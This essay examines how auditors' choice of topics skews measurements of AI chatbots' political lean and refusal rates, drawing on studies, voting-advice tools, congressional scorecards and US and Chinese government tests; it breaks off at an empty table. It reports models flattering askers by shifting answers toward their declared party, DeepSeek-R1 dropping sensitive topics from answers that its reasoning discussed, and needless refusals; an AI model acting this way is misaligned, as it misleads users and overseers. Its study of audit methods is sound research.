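# How the Choice of Topics Biases Audits of AI Values and Restrictions

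## What an audit of AI values measures, and who decides what to ask

To audit an AI model, someone sends it a set of requests, scores the replies and publishes a result about how the model behaves. The models here are large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which write text in response to a user's request (a "prompt"). Researchers, companies, newspapers and campaign groups have all run audits on political subjects. Most of these audits report that the models lean left, and some report that the models will not discuss certain subjects. In every audit, someone first had to decide which subjects to ask about.

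### Value audits and restriction audits

A value audit tests which positions, sympathies or priorities a model's answers express. For example, an auditor might ask a chatbot forty questions about housing, including whether cities should cap rents, and count how many answers favour tenants and how many favour landlords. A restriction audit tests which requests a model refuses, evades or answers only in part. The same auditor might ask for leaflets attacking the housing records of forty different mayors and count the refusals, including any reply that offers a paragraph on the value of civil debate instead of the leaflet.

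A chatbot that answers every question with "there are good arguments on both sides" and refuses to write any leaflet would look perfectly balanced in the value audit and close to useless in the restriction audit. Some real models come close to this. In *POW*, Azzopardi and Moshfeghi (2025) used the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire of 62 propositions that places a respondent on a map with two scales, economic (left to right) and social (libertarian to authoritarian), each running from −10 to +10. They had 27 models write a short essay on each proposition, both with no assigned viewpoint and in eight extreme political roles, and measured how much of the map the essays covered. OpenAI's GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V2, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, were both within a point of the centre by default, but GPT-4's essays covered 45% of the map and DeepSeek-V2's less than 6%. Google's Gemini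 2.0 Flash was well to the left by default and had the widest coverage of any model, 67%. A small area could also mean that a model is bad at playing roles, so the measure is only a rough guide to what a model refuses.

### The steps of an audit

An audit starts with a list of topics. Nothing about the model determines which topics belong on it, so the auditor chooses them. The auditor can include rents, border control, abortion or tariffs, and can ask one question about each or twenty.

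An audit's results also depend on how its questions are worded. Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, an audit for the Washington Post, put more than two dozen political questions to several models and told them to answer in no more than 30 words, at a ninth-grade reading level. OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers. A reply on the forum LessWrong, *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, repeated the test on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The left-only share fell to 62% without the word limit, and to 34% without any of the style instructions, none of which mentioned politics. Because 30 words leave little room for two sides, the Post measured which side a model presents when it has space for roughly one. That is useful to know, but it differs from what most users see.

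Auditors also disagree about whether a given prompt is neutral. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) reported that its models stayed close to objective on neutral or slightly slanted prompts and showed moderate bias on emotionally charged ones. MRC Free Speech America (2025), part of the conservative Media Research Center, objected that its own "entirely neutral" prompts had drawn biased answers. In one, the group asked for a one-word answer on whether Republicans or Democrats were more responsible for that year's government shutdown.

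The model may also adjust its answers to whoever seems to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ most. With no introduction, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats on 70% to 77% of the questions. Adding one sentence that identified the asker as a conservative Republican lowered the share to between 14% and 43%. Identifying the asker as a progressive Democrat instead raised it to between 85% and 93%, a smaller change from the baseline, partly because the share was already high. Leaving the asker out does not remove the problem, because when the models were asked to describe the likely asker of an unsigned question, 94% of the replies named a researcher, pollster or academic. Törnberg and Schimmel still regard the left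 lean under the usual prompts as real, but they object to treating it as fixed regardless of who is asking.

Then the auditor picks the models and the language. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras et al., 2026) tested 11 models in 16 languages on 14 topics. For each combination of model, language and topic, the model argued for a position, argued against it and wrote neutrally, and the study then located the neutral text on the line between the two arguments. About 88% of the variation came from the wording of the prompts within a single combination. Of the rest, language accounted for 62%, topic for 26% and the choice of model for 12%. Every model received the same translated phrases, so part of the language effect may come from the translation. Even so, an auditor who ranks models using only English prompts varies the factor that had the smallest effect of the three, the model, and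 holds constant the one that had the largest, the language.

An audit also needs a judge to score the answers, either a person or, increasingly, another model. When Amayuelas and colleagues gave the same pairs of texts to three judge models from different developers, the judges rated between 85.9% and 97.2% of the pairs even-handed, although they agreed on which topics were worst. Judges can differ on what "even-handed" means. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used the company's own model as the main judge and OpenAI's GPT-5 as a check, and the two agreed on 92% of cases. They disagreed most about Meta's Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 had sometimes rated a pair even-handed when one reply was polite and neutral but never did what the user had asked. A judge that counts refusals as balance can give a model a good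 score on values when the model is restricting its answers.

Finally, the auditor decides which results to combine into a summary score. Kaufman, Rahwan and Zaki (2025) compared 31 models with legislators, judges and a national sample of US voters and concluded that the models' small overall partisan lean was the net result of extreme views on particular topics, which cancelled out. A high failure rate can also be hard to interpret when it combines different kinds of failure. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported a study by the company Forum AI in which chatbots' answers about elections failed "on accuracy, bias, or source selection" 90% of the time. Nearly 36% of the answers contained a factual error, but readers can't tell from the 90% figure how many were biased.

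### Who runs audits, and what they have at stake

Developers audit their own products, and they have customers and governments to satisfy. An executive order by President Trump requires AI models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools", and Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic publicised its neutrality results while the administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI". A developer's interest does not make its results false, and in Anthropic's own table Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4 scored slightly above both Claude models. But Anthropic also wrote the questions, set the standard and supplied the judge for this test of its own models.

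Governments have foreign rivals and domestic critics. Regulators spent much of 2025 and 2026 warning about censorship in Chinese models such as DeepSeek, as Fortune (2026) reported, while researchers were finding censorship in American models too. A regulator can also use a finding to pressure a company, so developers have reason to care about the US Federal Trade Commission's proposed policy on ideological distortion in AI answers, which Calvert (2026) discusses in *Chilling Political Dissent*.

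When an advocacy group or think tank finds bias in an AI system, the finding also supports its cause. Fox News has covered complaints about chatbots and left-wing sources from the Media Research Center, which it calls right-leaning. The Future of Free Speech studies AI to develop guidelines that protect free expression, so it has reason to examine refusals most closely. The Manhattan Institute, a think tank that says it is committed to economic opportunity and individual liberty, published *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, in which Rozado acknowledges that political orientation tests "inevitably exhibit their own calibration biases".

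Academics are less involved in the political fight, but they need publishable results that others can compare with earlier work. This gives them a reason to reuse an old questionnaire even if it has faults.

Oversight bodies have an interest in defending their mandates. The best-known example is Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about content on its platforms. The Board's restriction audit, *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), took its subject from the Board's earlier cases on government pressure. Meta funds the Board, as The Next Web's *An Oversight Board study says top AI models are stifling political speech* points out, and the audit tested Meta's models among others.

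### Where the topics come from

Given all these interests, one would expect auditors to explain their topic lists with some care. Often they give a sentence.

Peng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Partisan Leaning*, tested 43 models from the United States, Europe, China and the Middle East on nine topics. They took their questions from two established sources of American opinion research, the American National Election Studies and the Pew Research Center, because the topics are central to that research and relevant to the American public. This is a sensible way to get well-tested questions, but it means that the political profile of a model built in Abu Dhabi or Hangzhou rests on questions about US elections and the US border. Peng and colleagues also classed climate change as less polarised and so left it out of their partisan score, whereas Amayuelas and colleagues found it to be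 one of the three topics on which models treated the two sides least evenly.

Developers have also said little about how they choose topics. OpenAI took its 100 topics from the platforms of the major US parties and from "culturally salient issues", but did not explain who decided which issues were salient, or how. Anthropic published its questions, which many auditors don't do, but did not explain in its announcement how it chose its 150 topics. It acknowledged that an ideal test might weight topics by their importance to the public, but its own averages counted every pair of prompts equally.

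Auditors also reuse questions or topics that others compiled. The Post took its questions from a study by researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford. The Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) describes that study as covering "30 of the most salient issues in American politics". Harrison's *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (2025) reports that some of the prompts came from the survey's own respondents, a modest check on the researchers' judgement. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026) took all 28 of its topics from one existing collection of debates, and only nine of those topics concern economics.

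The Political Compass Test is the most familiar of the existing questionnaires that audits reuse. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) justifies using it as "an established diagnostic tool" and cites nine earlier papers. Think tanks use similar material. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable* tested seven chatbots with ready-made political quizzes. Yet the Political Compass Test, which includes a proposition about astrology, has little documentation of how its propositions were developed or tried out, as *Only a Little to the Left* (Faulborn, Sen and colleagues, 2025) pointed out.

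In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the Political Compass test's hidden scoring by submitting 372 random sets of answers to its website. Only 18 propositions count toward the economic scale, compared with 43 for the social scale, and one about monopolies counts toward neither. The test dates from 2001, and its centre need not match the middle of opinion in any country. In the design Debevc and colleagues used, a model that guesses at random also ends up in the centre.

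One argument for still using the Political Compass Test is that a shared test makes studies comparable. *Political Ideology Shifts* also cites earlier evidence that models lean the same way across many different tests, so the direction of the lean may well be the same on another questionnaire. The size of the lean is less certain. Faulborn and colleagues gave the same models items from the World Values Survey, a long-running academic survey, and found that the Political Compass Test exaggerated the bias of some of them, including GPT-3.5. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) makes the broader criticism that selection bias is "hard to avoid" when experts write the questions.

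The choice of topics affects an audit's result because models lean more on some subjects than on others. Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rangel (2025), in *Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence*, found that both the degree and the direction of ChatGPT's skew depended on the theme. In the tests by Amayuelas and colleagues, 85.5% of all pairs of texts counted as even-handed, but on gender, immigration and climate change the figure was between 60% and 75%. An audit of only those three topics would have made the same models look much less even-handed. Auditors also cannot safely rely on their own expectations about which topics will cause problems. Amayuelas and colleagues had expected language to matter more on value-laden topics than on technical ones, but found no significant difference.

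The LessWrong reply to the Post shows how much the choice of questions alone can change a result. In its last step, the reply kept the prompts unchanged but dropped questions its author considered fringe, such as whether the United States should conquer territory for resources. It kept a question only if at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. GPT-5.5's left-only share fell from 34% to 15.8%, and that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 9.3% to zero. The rule is reasonable, but it was chosen by someone who already thought the Post's result was misleading. Someone who prefers the longer list can argue that how a model treats unpopular positions is also part of its politics.

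An auditor's choice of topics can introduce topic selection bias, which is the gap between the audit's result and the result over the full set of topics the audit is supposed to describe. When an auditor reports that a model leans left, or that it will not criticise a government, the finding may partly reflect which topics the auditor chose.

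## Topic selection bias defined and measured

The argument that an audit's score depends on the auditor has three premises:

1. No outside rule fixes the topic list, so the auditor picks it.
2. The auditor's picks follow the auditor's expectations about the model.
3. The model behaves differently on different topics.

If all three are true, two auditors who expect different things will pick different topics and publish different scores for the same model, even if both are honest and careful.

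### What would defeat each premise

The first premise fails if the auditor takes the topics from a record that someone else compiled for another purpose, such as every motion a parliament voted on in a given year. But the auditor still chose the parliament and the year, so a weaker version of the premise usually still holds.

The second fails if the auditor draws the topics at random, or has to agree on them with someone who expects the opposite result. It also fails if the auditor's expectations are no better than chance, because a list of topics on which they expect refusals is then in effect a random list. The bias is therefore likely to be worst among auditors who know the models well.

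The third premise fails if a model behaves the same way on every topic. A model that refuses one request in ten on every subject will score 10% on any list. The evidence so far is against such uniformity. Amayuelas and colleagues found gaps between topics, and Törnberg and Schimmel's results show a similar pattern. Their six models gave answers closer to those of Democrats than to those of Republicans on 57% to 63% of 1,540 Pew Research Center survey questions, but on 75% to 82% of the 293 questions that divided the parties most. The models, prompt and scoring were the same in both cases.

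The argument applies only to audits that report a rate or an average. An auditor who wants to show that a model will not discuss a particular massacre should ask about that massacre, and the finding is valid regardless of how the auditor chose the topic. Topic selection becomes a problem when the auditor combines a list of such cases and reports that the model refuses a third of political requests.

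### How large the bias can be

To calculate the bias, we need the reference set, which is the full set of topics, with weights, that the audit's result is supposed to describe. For each topic in it, let b be the model's behaviour (for example, the share of requests it refuses) and let p be the chance that the auditor includes the topic. Then:

expected audit mean = mean(b) + Cov(p, b) / mean(p)

The first term is the result over the whole reference set, and the second is the topic selection bias. The covariance, Cov(p, b), is positive when the auditor is more likely to include topics where the model refuses more, and negative when the auditor is less likely to include them. If every topic has the same chance of inclusion, or if the model behaves the same way on every topic, the covariance and the bias are both zero.

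A topic with twice the chance of inclusion counts twice as much in the expected result, so that result is the average of b weighted by p, or mean(pb) / mean(p). By the definition of covariance, mean(pb) equals mean(p) × mean(b) + Cov(p, b), and dividing by mean(p) gives the formula. The formula is exact for a list of fixed length and a close approximation when the length varies. Survey statisticians use it to calculate the error in a poll when some kinds of people are less likely to answer.

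Suppose the reference set has 100 topics of equal weight. A model refuses 50% of requests on 20 of them and 5% on the other 80, so its true refusal rate is 14%. One auditor expects refusals and has a good idea of where to find them, so he includes each high-refusal topic with probability 0.8 and each of the others with probability 0.1. The mean inclusion probability is 0.24 and its covariance with the refusal rate is 0.0504, so the bias is 0.0504 / 0.24, or 21 percentage points. The auditor should expect to report a refusal rate of 35%. A second auditor thinks the worry about refusals is overblown and includes each high-refusal topic with probability 0.1 and each of the others with probability 0.8.

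| How the topics are chosen | Chance for each high-refusal topic | Chance for each other topic | Expected number of topics | Expected refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By an auditor who expects refusals | 0.8 | 0.1 | 24 | 35% |
| By an auditor who does not | 0.1 | 0.8 | 66 | 6% |
| By lot | 0.24 | 0.24 | 24 | 14% |

Even if both auditors published every question and scored every answer correctly, one would still report more than five times as many refusals as the other. The two covariances are equal in size but opposite in sign. The bias is larger for the first auditor because its list is shorter, so the covariance is divided by a smaller mean(p).

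### Why more questions do not help

An auditor might hope to fix this by asking more questions about each topic. That changes neither p nor b, so the bias stays where it was. It also does little about chance error, which remains even when the auditor draws the topics at random. The variance of the audit's result is roughly:

(variance between topics / number of topics) + (variance within topics / total number of questions)

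Extra requests on the same topics shrink only the second term. In a much larger reference set with the same one-in-five share of high-refusal topics, the topics' refusal rates would have a standard deviation of 18 percentage points. An auditor who drew nine topics at random (the number Peng and colleagues used) and sent ten requests on each would get a standard error of 6.8 points. Sending 1,000 requests on each topic, or 9,000 in all, would lower the error only to 6.0 points. Keeping the total at 90 requests but sending each on a different randomly drawn topic would lower it to 3.7 points.

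An auditor who treated the 9,000 requests as independent of each other would also be overconfident in the result, because the reported error of about 0.4 points would be about 16 times too small.

Psychologists have written about this problem for decades under the name of stimulus sampling. Their experiments often use many participants but only a few stimuli, meaning the pictures, stories or people to which the participants respond. If a researcher shows a thousand people one photograph of a man and one of a woman, any difference in their reactions may come from those two particular faces. In *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation*, Wells and Windschitl (1999) argued that using too few stimuli can limit how far a result generalizes and also mislead the researcher about what the experiment measured. They tested 106 undergraduates, 72 graduate students and 48 psychology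 faculty, who overlooked the need for more stimuli unless the problem was rather obvious. Chatbot auditors probably overlook it too, given that trained psychologists did.

Wolsiefer, drawing on a 2012 paper by Judd, Westfall and Kenny among others, explains that if researchers ignore the variation between stimuli, their results generalise to new participants only when those participants see exactly the same stimuli. By the same reasoning, auditors who ignore the variation between topics can predict only what the model would do if asked about those same topics again.

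*Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* adds that an experiment's power, its chance of detecting a real effect, typically does not approach certainty no matter how many participants the researcher recruits. The paper's cautionary example is the "risky shift", the supposed tendency of groups to make bolder decisions than their members would alone. Almost all studies of it used a single set of stimuli, which later turned out to be highly unrepresentative. Auditors who keep reusing the Political Compass Test take a similar risk.

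Simonsohn (2025) disagrees with this tradition in *Stimulus Plots*, arguing that psychologists have thought about stimulus selection in the wrong way for at least 60 years. He says they should choose stimuli that make the comparison within an experiment sound, and worry less about whether other stimuli would produce an effect of the same size. This advice is reasonable for someone testing whether an effect exists, and it may suit an audit that only compares how a model treats two sides. It is less helpful to an auditor who reports how often a model refuses, because reporting that rate implies a claim about topics the audit left out.

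### Evidence from voting-advice tools

Voting-advice tools show how much a result can change when only the list of statements changes. A voter agrees or disagrees with a few dozen statements on a website, and the site names the party whose positions match best. *Voting Aid Applications and the Effect of Statement Selection* (Walgrave, Nuytemans and Pepermans, 2009) examines a Belgian tool from 2007. Political scientists from four universities had drafted 50 statements, balanced them by issue and direction, and obtained the parties' agreement to the list, and the public version used 36 of them.

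Walgrave and colleagues put all 50 statements to a random sample of 1,000 Belgians. They then drew 500,000 random sets of 36 statements and calculated which party each person would have matched best under each set. The Christian democrats' share of the matches ranged from 5% to 32%, and the Flemish liberals' from 0.3% to 23%.

These are the extremes of half a million draws, and most sets gave much less dramatic results. In about two-thirds of all sets, the Christian democrats were within roughly four points of their 16% average. But any two sets of 36 statements out of 50 share at least 22, and nobody was trying to favour a party. An auditor who writes a list from scratch can move the result much further, on purpose or not.

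Drawing statements at random also cannot correct a slant in the pool they come from. Across all the sets, the Flemish socialists averaged 39% of the matches, although they won 16% of the vote in 2007. The two figures need not agree, since people do not vote on issues alone. But Walgrave and colleagues took the pattern to suggest that a batch of statements inherently tends to favour certain parties, and that another batch might favour different ones.

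They also cite an earlier comparison of two Dutch tools from the 2006 election, in which only 43% of the people who used both got the same advice. Some of that disagreement may come from how the tools matched voters with parties. The advice is not arbitrary, however, since *A perfect match?* (2014) found that the Belgian tool's output resembled what a simple left-right model of voting would predict.

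### Evidence from legislators' scorecards

In the United States, interest groups rate members of Congress by picking about 20 votes a year and counting how often each member voted the group's way. Two of the best-known groups are the liberal Americans for Democratic Action (ADA) and the American Conservative Union (ACU). They are a good test of the second premise because they have opposing politics and choose from the same set of votes. Brunell, Koetzle and colleagues (1999) report in *The R2 = .93* that only one of the 20 Senate votes ADA scored in 1995 was also on the ACU's list.

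Even so, the two groups' ratings of senators between 1971 and 1996 had a correlation of −0.93. This is the best evidence against worrying too much about topic lists, because the groups were opponents who chose almost entirely different votes and still ranked senators in nearly the same order, but reversed.

The scores themselves agreed much less well. Of the House members who got the ACU's lowest score, 0, only 18.5% got a perfect 100 from the ADA, and only 44% got 90 or more. Brunell and colleagues found that each group made fine distinctions among its friends but gave its enemies similarly low scores. For AI audits, this suggests that changing the topics may affect a ranking of models less than a claim such as "this model refuses 35% of requests". I would not rely on this too heavily, though, because votes in Congress fall largely along a single left-right line. Kaufman and colleagues found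 that models can be extreme on particular topics in ways that cancel out overall, so their rankings may be less stable.

The political scientist James Snyder argued in 1992 that scorecards also make legislators look more extreme than they are. *Pick Your Poison* (Kisaalita, 2020) explains his argument that interest groups prefer close votes to lopsided ones. A close vote usually splits the chamber near the middle, so a moderate just to the left of the split gets the same mark as a left-wing radical. A scorecard of such votes pushes most members' scores towards 0 or 100.

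Kisaalita gives the example of four Senate votes in April 2017 on the way to confirming Neil Gorsuch to the Supreme Court. Three Democrats (Heidi Heitkamp, Joe Manchin and Joe Donnelly) sided with the Republicans on three of them. The ACU scored only the other vote, on which every senator voted with their party. For that year, it rated Heitkamp and Donnelly 0% and Manchin 8%.

However, when Kisaalita tested Snyder's claim on House ratings from 1980 to 2017, she found the reverse. On a scale from −2 to 2, the parties were on average 1.83 apart in both groups' ratings, compared with 2.07 on her own comparison list of 20 votes a year. She attributes this to the groups choosing votes that divide their own side, which lets them put pressure on individual members. But she built her list from the votes that best separated liberals from conservatives, which would itself tend to widen the gap between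 the parties' scores.

Kisaalita drew hundreds of random samples of 25 or 100 votes and found that the resulting positions for legislators were consistent with the full record, as the formula predicts when every vote has the same chance of inclusion. Samples restricted to one kind of vote could do much worse. Votes on approving the chamber's journal, for instance, gave positions that did not match the full record at all.

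### Why the reference set is contested

Researchers who study Congress can check a scorecard against a complete list of recorded votes, but AI auditors have no comparable list of topics. Walgrave and colleagues point out that voting-advice tools have no "natural" set of statements and that the number of possible statements is infinite. The same is true of topics for a chatbot. An auditor could draw topics from what users ask about, what parliaments debate, what voters consider important, or what governments punish people for saying. These are all reasonable choices, but they can lead to very different results.

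In the example with 100 topics, suppose that the 20 high-refusal topics account for only 2% of what users ask about. Weighted by use, the model's refusal rate is then 5.9%. If the same topics account for 60% of what political journalists ask about, the rate for journalists is 32%. The auditor who reported 35% can reply that this figure is correct for a reference set in which those topics carry two-thirds of the weight. An auditor could defend the result from any list this way, because there is always some set of weights that makes it correct.

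It makes little sense to call a list of topics biased or unbiased until someone has said what it is supposed to represent. An auditor who chooses that reference set after seeing the results can defend almost any list. Reasonable people could disagree about which of Törnberg and Schimmel's two figures to use. The full list of 1,540 questions dilutes the lean because it includes questions that Democrats and Republicans answer in nearly the same way, and on those, which party a model resembles more is close to chance. The 293 most divisive questions represent partisan disputes better, but they represent public opinion as a whole less well.

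Weighting statements can make the choice of statements matter more. When Walgrave and colleagues repeated their simulation with each statement weighted by how much attention each party gave the issue in its manifesto, the average standard deviation of a party's share rose from 4.3 to 5.5 points. An auditor can report the result under several weightings, but someone still has to choose which weightings to use.

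### Telling topic selection bias from other problems

A skewed score can have causes other than topic selection, which an auditor can identify by changing one part of the audit while keeping the rest fixed. If the score changes when the auditor rewords the questions but keeps the topics, the cause is wording. The Political Compass Test has this problem. Törnberg and Schimmel classified 36 of its propositions as right-wing, 20 as left-wing and six as not political. Someone who mildly agreed with every proposition would score about 0.26 points to the right of centre on their scale, which runs from −2 to +2. Rewriting some propositions so that agreement counted as left-wing would remove the problem without changing the topics.

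Judge bias is the easiest to isolate, because the auditor can have a different judge score the same answers. Any change in the scores must then come from the judge.

The model's guess about who is asking is harder to deal with, because every prompt gives some hint. Törnberg and Schimmel found that models shift towards the asker's declared party. In April 2026 they asked six models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek 1,643 questions: the Political Compass Test, 25 questions from a Pew quiz on political types, and 1,556 from Pew surveys conducted between 2017 and 2021. They then repeated 587 of the questions with introductions such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question."

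With that sentence, the models also moved right on the Political Compass Test, DeepSeek-R1 from −1.26 to +0.73 and GPT-5 from −1.07 to +0.47. Only GPT-4o stayed left of centre, moving from −1.12 to −0.50. On the survey questions, the models moved on average about eight times as far towards a Republican asker as towards a Democratic one.

Törnberg and Schimmel think this is because an ordinary audit prompt already suggests that the asker wants a left-leaning answer. To check, they took the 30 most partisan questions and asked the models which answer the asker wanted to hear. When the asker gave no introduction, the models named the Democratic answer 75% of the time, which is much closer to the 87% for a self-described progressive Democrat than to the 19% for a self-described conservative Republican.

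The models may instead have treated the introduction as an instruction to answer like a Republican. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably played some part, but argue that it cannot fully explain the shift, because the models that started furthest to the left moved furthest to the right (a correlation of 0.80). I find this argument weak. There were only six models, and if they all ended up in roughly the same place, the ones that started further left would have moved further whatever the reason.

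The experiment also shows that the two problems can compound each other. On the 500 most partisan survey questions, the conservative introduction moved the models away from Democrats' answers by about 0.15, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible distance. On the 30 most partisan, it moved them by 0.47. An auditor who wanted to show that models tell people what they want to hear could roughly triple the measured effect by using only those 30 questions.

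Few people announce their party before asking a chatbot a question, so the effect in ordinary use may be much smaller. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton University, tested this. In the last days before the November 2026 midterms, 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races used their own accounts to ask the same questions, each twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. Two AI judges rated the slant of each answer from −3 (Democratic) to +3 (Republican) without being shown the memory setting.

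With memory on, the answers moved towards the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations on average. The judges found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to questions about how to vote. Individual answers sometimes changed more. For example, one Michigan Democrat got a balanced answer with memory off and one recommending the Democratic candidate with memory on.

These results are preliminary, and they may understate the effect of memory, because chatbots often have access to a user's name and rough location even with memory off. The results also depend on which questions the project's political scientists selected. Memory changed answers about the news most, so a list with more news questions would probably have shown a larger effect.

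## Audits that test one government's forbidden subjects

Some auditors choose every topic to test a single suspicion. A common suspicion in 2025 and 2026 was that Chinese models repeat the positions of the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) and avoid the subjects it forbids. A list of only those subjects gives a badly biased estimate of how a model behaves in general, but it may be a good list for auditors who want to know only about those subjects.

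### CAISI's tests of DeepSeek and Kimi

The best-known audit of this kind comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. Most of the tests covered coding, science, security and cost, but CAISI also reported that the DeepSeek models echoed four times as many "inaccurate and misleading CCP narratives" as the American models.

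The suspicion behind this test was official US policy. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese models and to look for "malign foreign influence" from adversaries' AI. It does not direct CAISI to check whether American models repeat the American government's positions.

The political test had 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. CAISI built its private tests with academic institutions and other federal agencies, but did not disclose in its announcement who wrote these questions or how the writers chose the subjects. The State Department may have been involved. That July, *US scrutinizes Chinese AI for ideological bias memo shows*, a Reuters story in The Standard, had described a memo about State and Commerce officials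 testing Chinese models with standard lists of questions in Chinese and English. The officials scored whether a model engaged with each question and how closely its answer matched Beijing's talking points.

CAISI later defined its "CCP alignment score" as the average percentage of CCP talking points that a model's answer agrees with. If each question comes with ten talking points, a score of 10% could mean that the model agrees with one of them in every answer, or with all ten in a tenth of its answers and none in the rest. CAISI also presents the score as a measure of censorship, but it measures the positions a model takes, so this is a value audit. Under CAISI's definition, a model that refused every question would agree with no talking points and get zero, the best possible score.

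The gap between Chinese and American models depended heavily on the language. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, reports that DeepSeek V3.1 repeated talking points 5% of the time in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models. That is about twice the American rate in English and four to six times the American rate in Chinese.

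The difference between languages was even larger when CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November 2025. Kimi agreed with about 26% of the talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI warned against comparing these results with those in its DeepSeek report, such as V3.1's 12%, because it had since added questions and talking points. It also ran two older DeepSeek models on the larger set, and Kimi's score in Chinese was about the same as that of one of them, R1-0528. Retesting old models whenever the list changes is the right way to keep the results comparable.

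CAISI's more recent evaluations of Chinese models have left out politics. CAISI (2026) reported only capability and cost for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), written with Britain's AI Security Institute, covered only hacking.

The V4 Pro evaluation contains a good example of selection. On the tests DeepSeek chose to publish, V4 Pro looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier, but on CAISI's own tests it looked like a model released eight months earlier. CAISI noted that it had committed to its tests in advance and had not picked them by their results. Committing in advance would also help in a political audit, although an auditor could still choose topics based on the results they expected.

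### Censored topics and a small baseline

An auditor who suspects censorship can take topics from a record of what a government has censored. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, used the archive of China Digital Times, a news organisation that preserves material censored in China. They found 646 topics, each linked to at least one article that Chinese censors had removed, and asked DeepSeek-R1 in Mandarin to comment on each as a "social issue in China". The removals show that Chinese censors considered these topics sensitive.

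DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so Qiu and colleagues could compare the two. Twelve topics (1.9%) produced an error message or a blank reply. On another 72 (about 11%), the reasoning mentioned words from the topic but the final answer contained none of them. These answers, which Qiu and colleagues also treat as censored, were most common on law, politics and history. A keyword count is a crude measure, since an answer can discuss a subject in different words, but counting only refusals would have missed most of the suppression they found.

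For comparison, Qiu and colleagues hand-picked 20 topics that were unrelated to China and seemed unlikely to trigger censorship. DeepSeek suppressed none of these topics, which included the 2023 Turing Award, global warming and "Florida Man".

However, the baseline has only 20 topics. Even if DeepSeek suppressed such topics at the same 13% rate as the censored ones, an auditor who drew 20 at random would see no suppression about 6% of the time. There is stronger evidence for a difference on a finer measure, the share of topic words in the reasoning that also appeared in the answer. This share was lower for the censored topics than for the baseline, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001 for topics about events and 0.029 for broader themes).

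The two lists also differ in more than sensitivity, a problem that a larger baseline of the same kind would not have fixed. The censored topics in the large list all concern China, and their prompts included the words "in China", but neither is true of the small list. DeepSeek might therefore be cautious about China in general. To rule this out, Qiu and colleagues would have needed to test uncontroversial Chinese topics, such as railway timetables or regional cooking.

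The audit detected no censorship on the 37 topics about technology, science, the environment and rural life, although these also concerned China and came from the same archive as the other topics. This suggests that mentioning China was not enough to trigger suppression. It also shows that Chinese censors and DeepSeek do not treat exactly the same subjects as sensitive.

### What China tests its own models for

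China also requires tests of its models, but it defines failure very differently. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), issued by the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, is the national standard for public AI services that can shape opinion or mobilise people. The organisations that drafted it included DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

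The standard lists 31 types of risk, and at least 90% of a model's sampled answers must contain none of them. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from a think tank in Slovakia, explains that violations of "core socialist values" are one category, alongside discrimination, commercial violations, infringement of people's rights and unreliable answers. Companies must submit 2,000 test questions before launching a service. A model can pass a question on a political risk by refusing it or by answering within state-approved limits.

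The standard also limits refusals. Models must refuse questions that are "obviously extreme" or that obviously invite illegal or "unhealthy" content, but "all other questions shall be answered". According to Tech Jacks Solutions, to check this a company needs a bank of at least 500 questions that the model must refuse and another bank of 500 that it must not. Testers sample 300 from each bank. The model has to refuse at least 95% of the forbidden questions and no more than 5% of the legitimate ones.

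The rule against needless refusals is sensible, and American developers could benefit from one too. But the result depends on who picks the legitimate questions. The questions are not public, and CEIAS thinks the companies most likely write them. A company could fill its question bank with questions about cooking and geography, pass easily, and still sell a model that refuses harmless questions about elections. An auditor makes the same error by including too few topics on which the model refuses.

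The American and Chinese tests can score the same answer in opposite ways. *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) includes a multiple-choice question about sovereignty over Ren'ai Reef, which China and the Philippines both claim. It labels DeepSeek-V3's answer a "direct misjudgment" and R1's a "safe response" because R1 avoided choosing an option. The US officials in the Reuters story counted support for China's claims in the South China Sea as alignment with Beijing and recorded whether a model engaged with the question at all.

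| Answer about a disputed reef | US officials' tests | China's required test |
|---|---|---|
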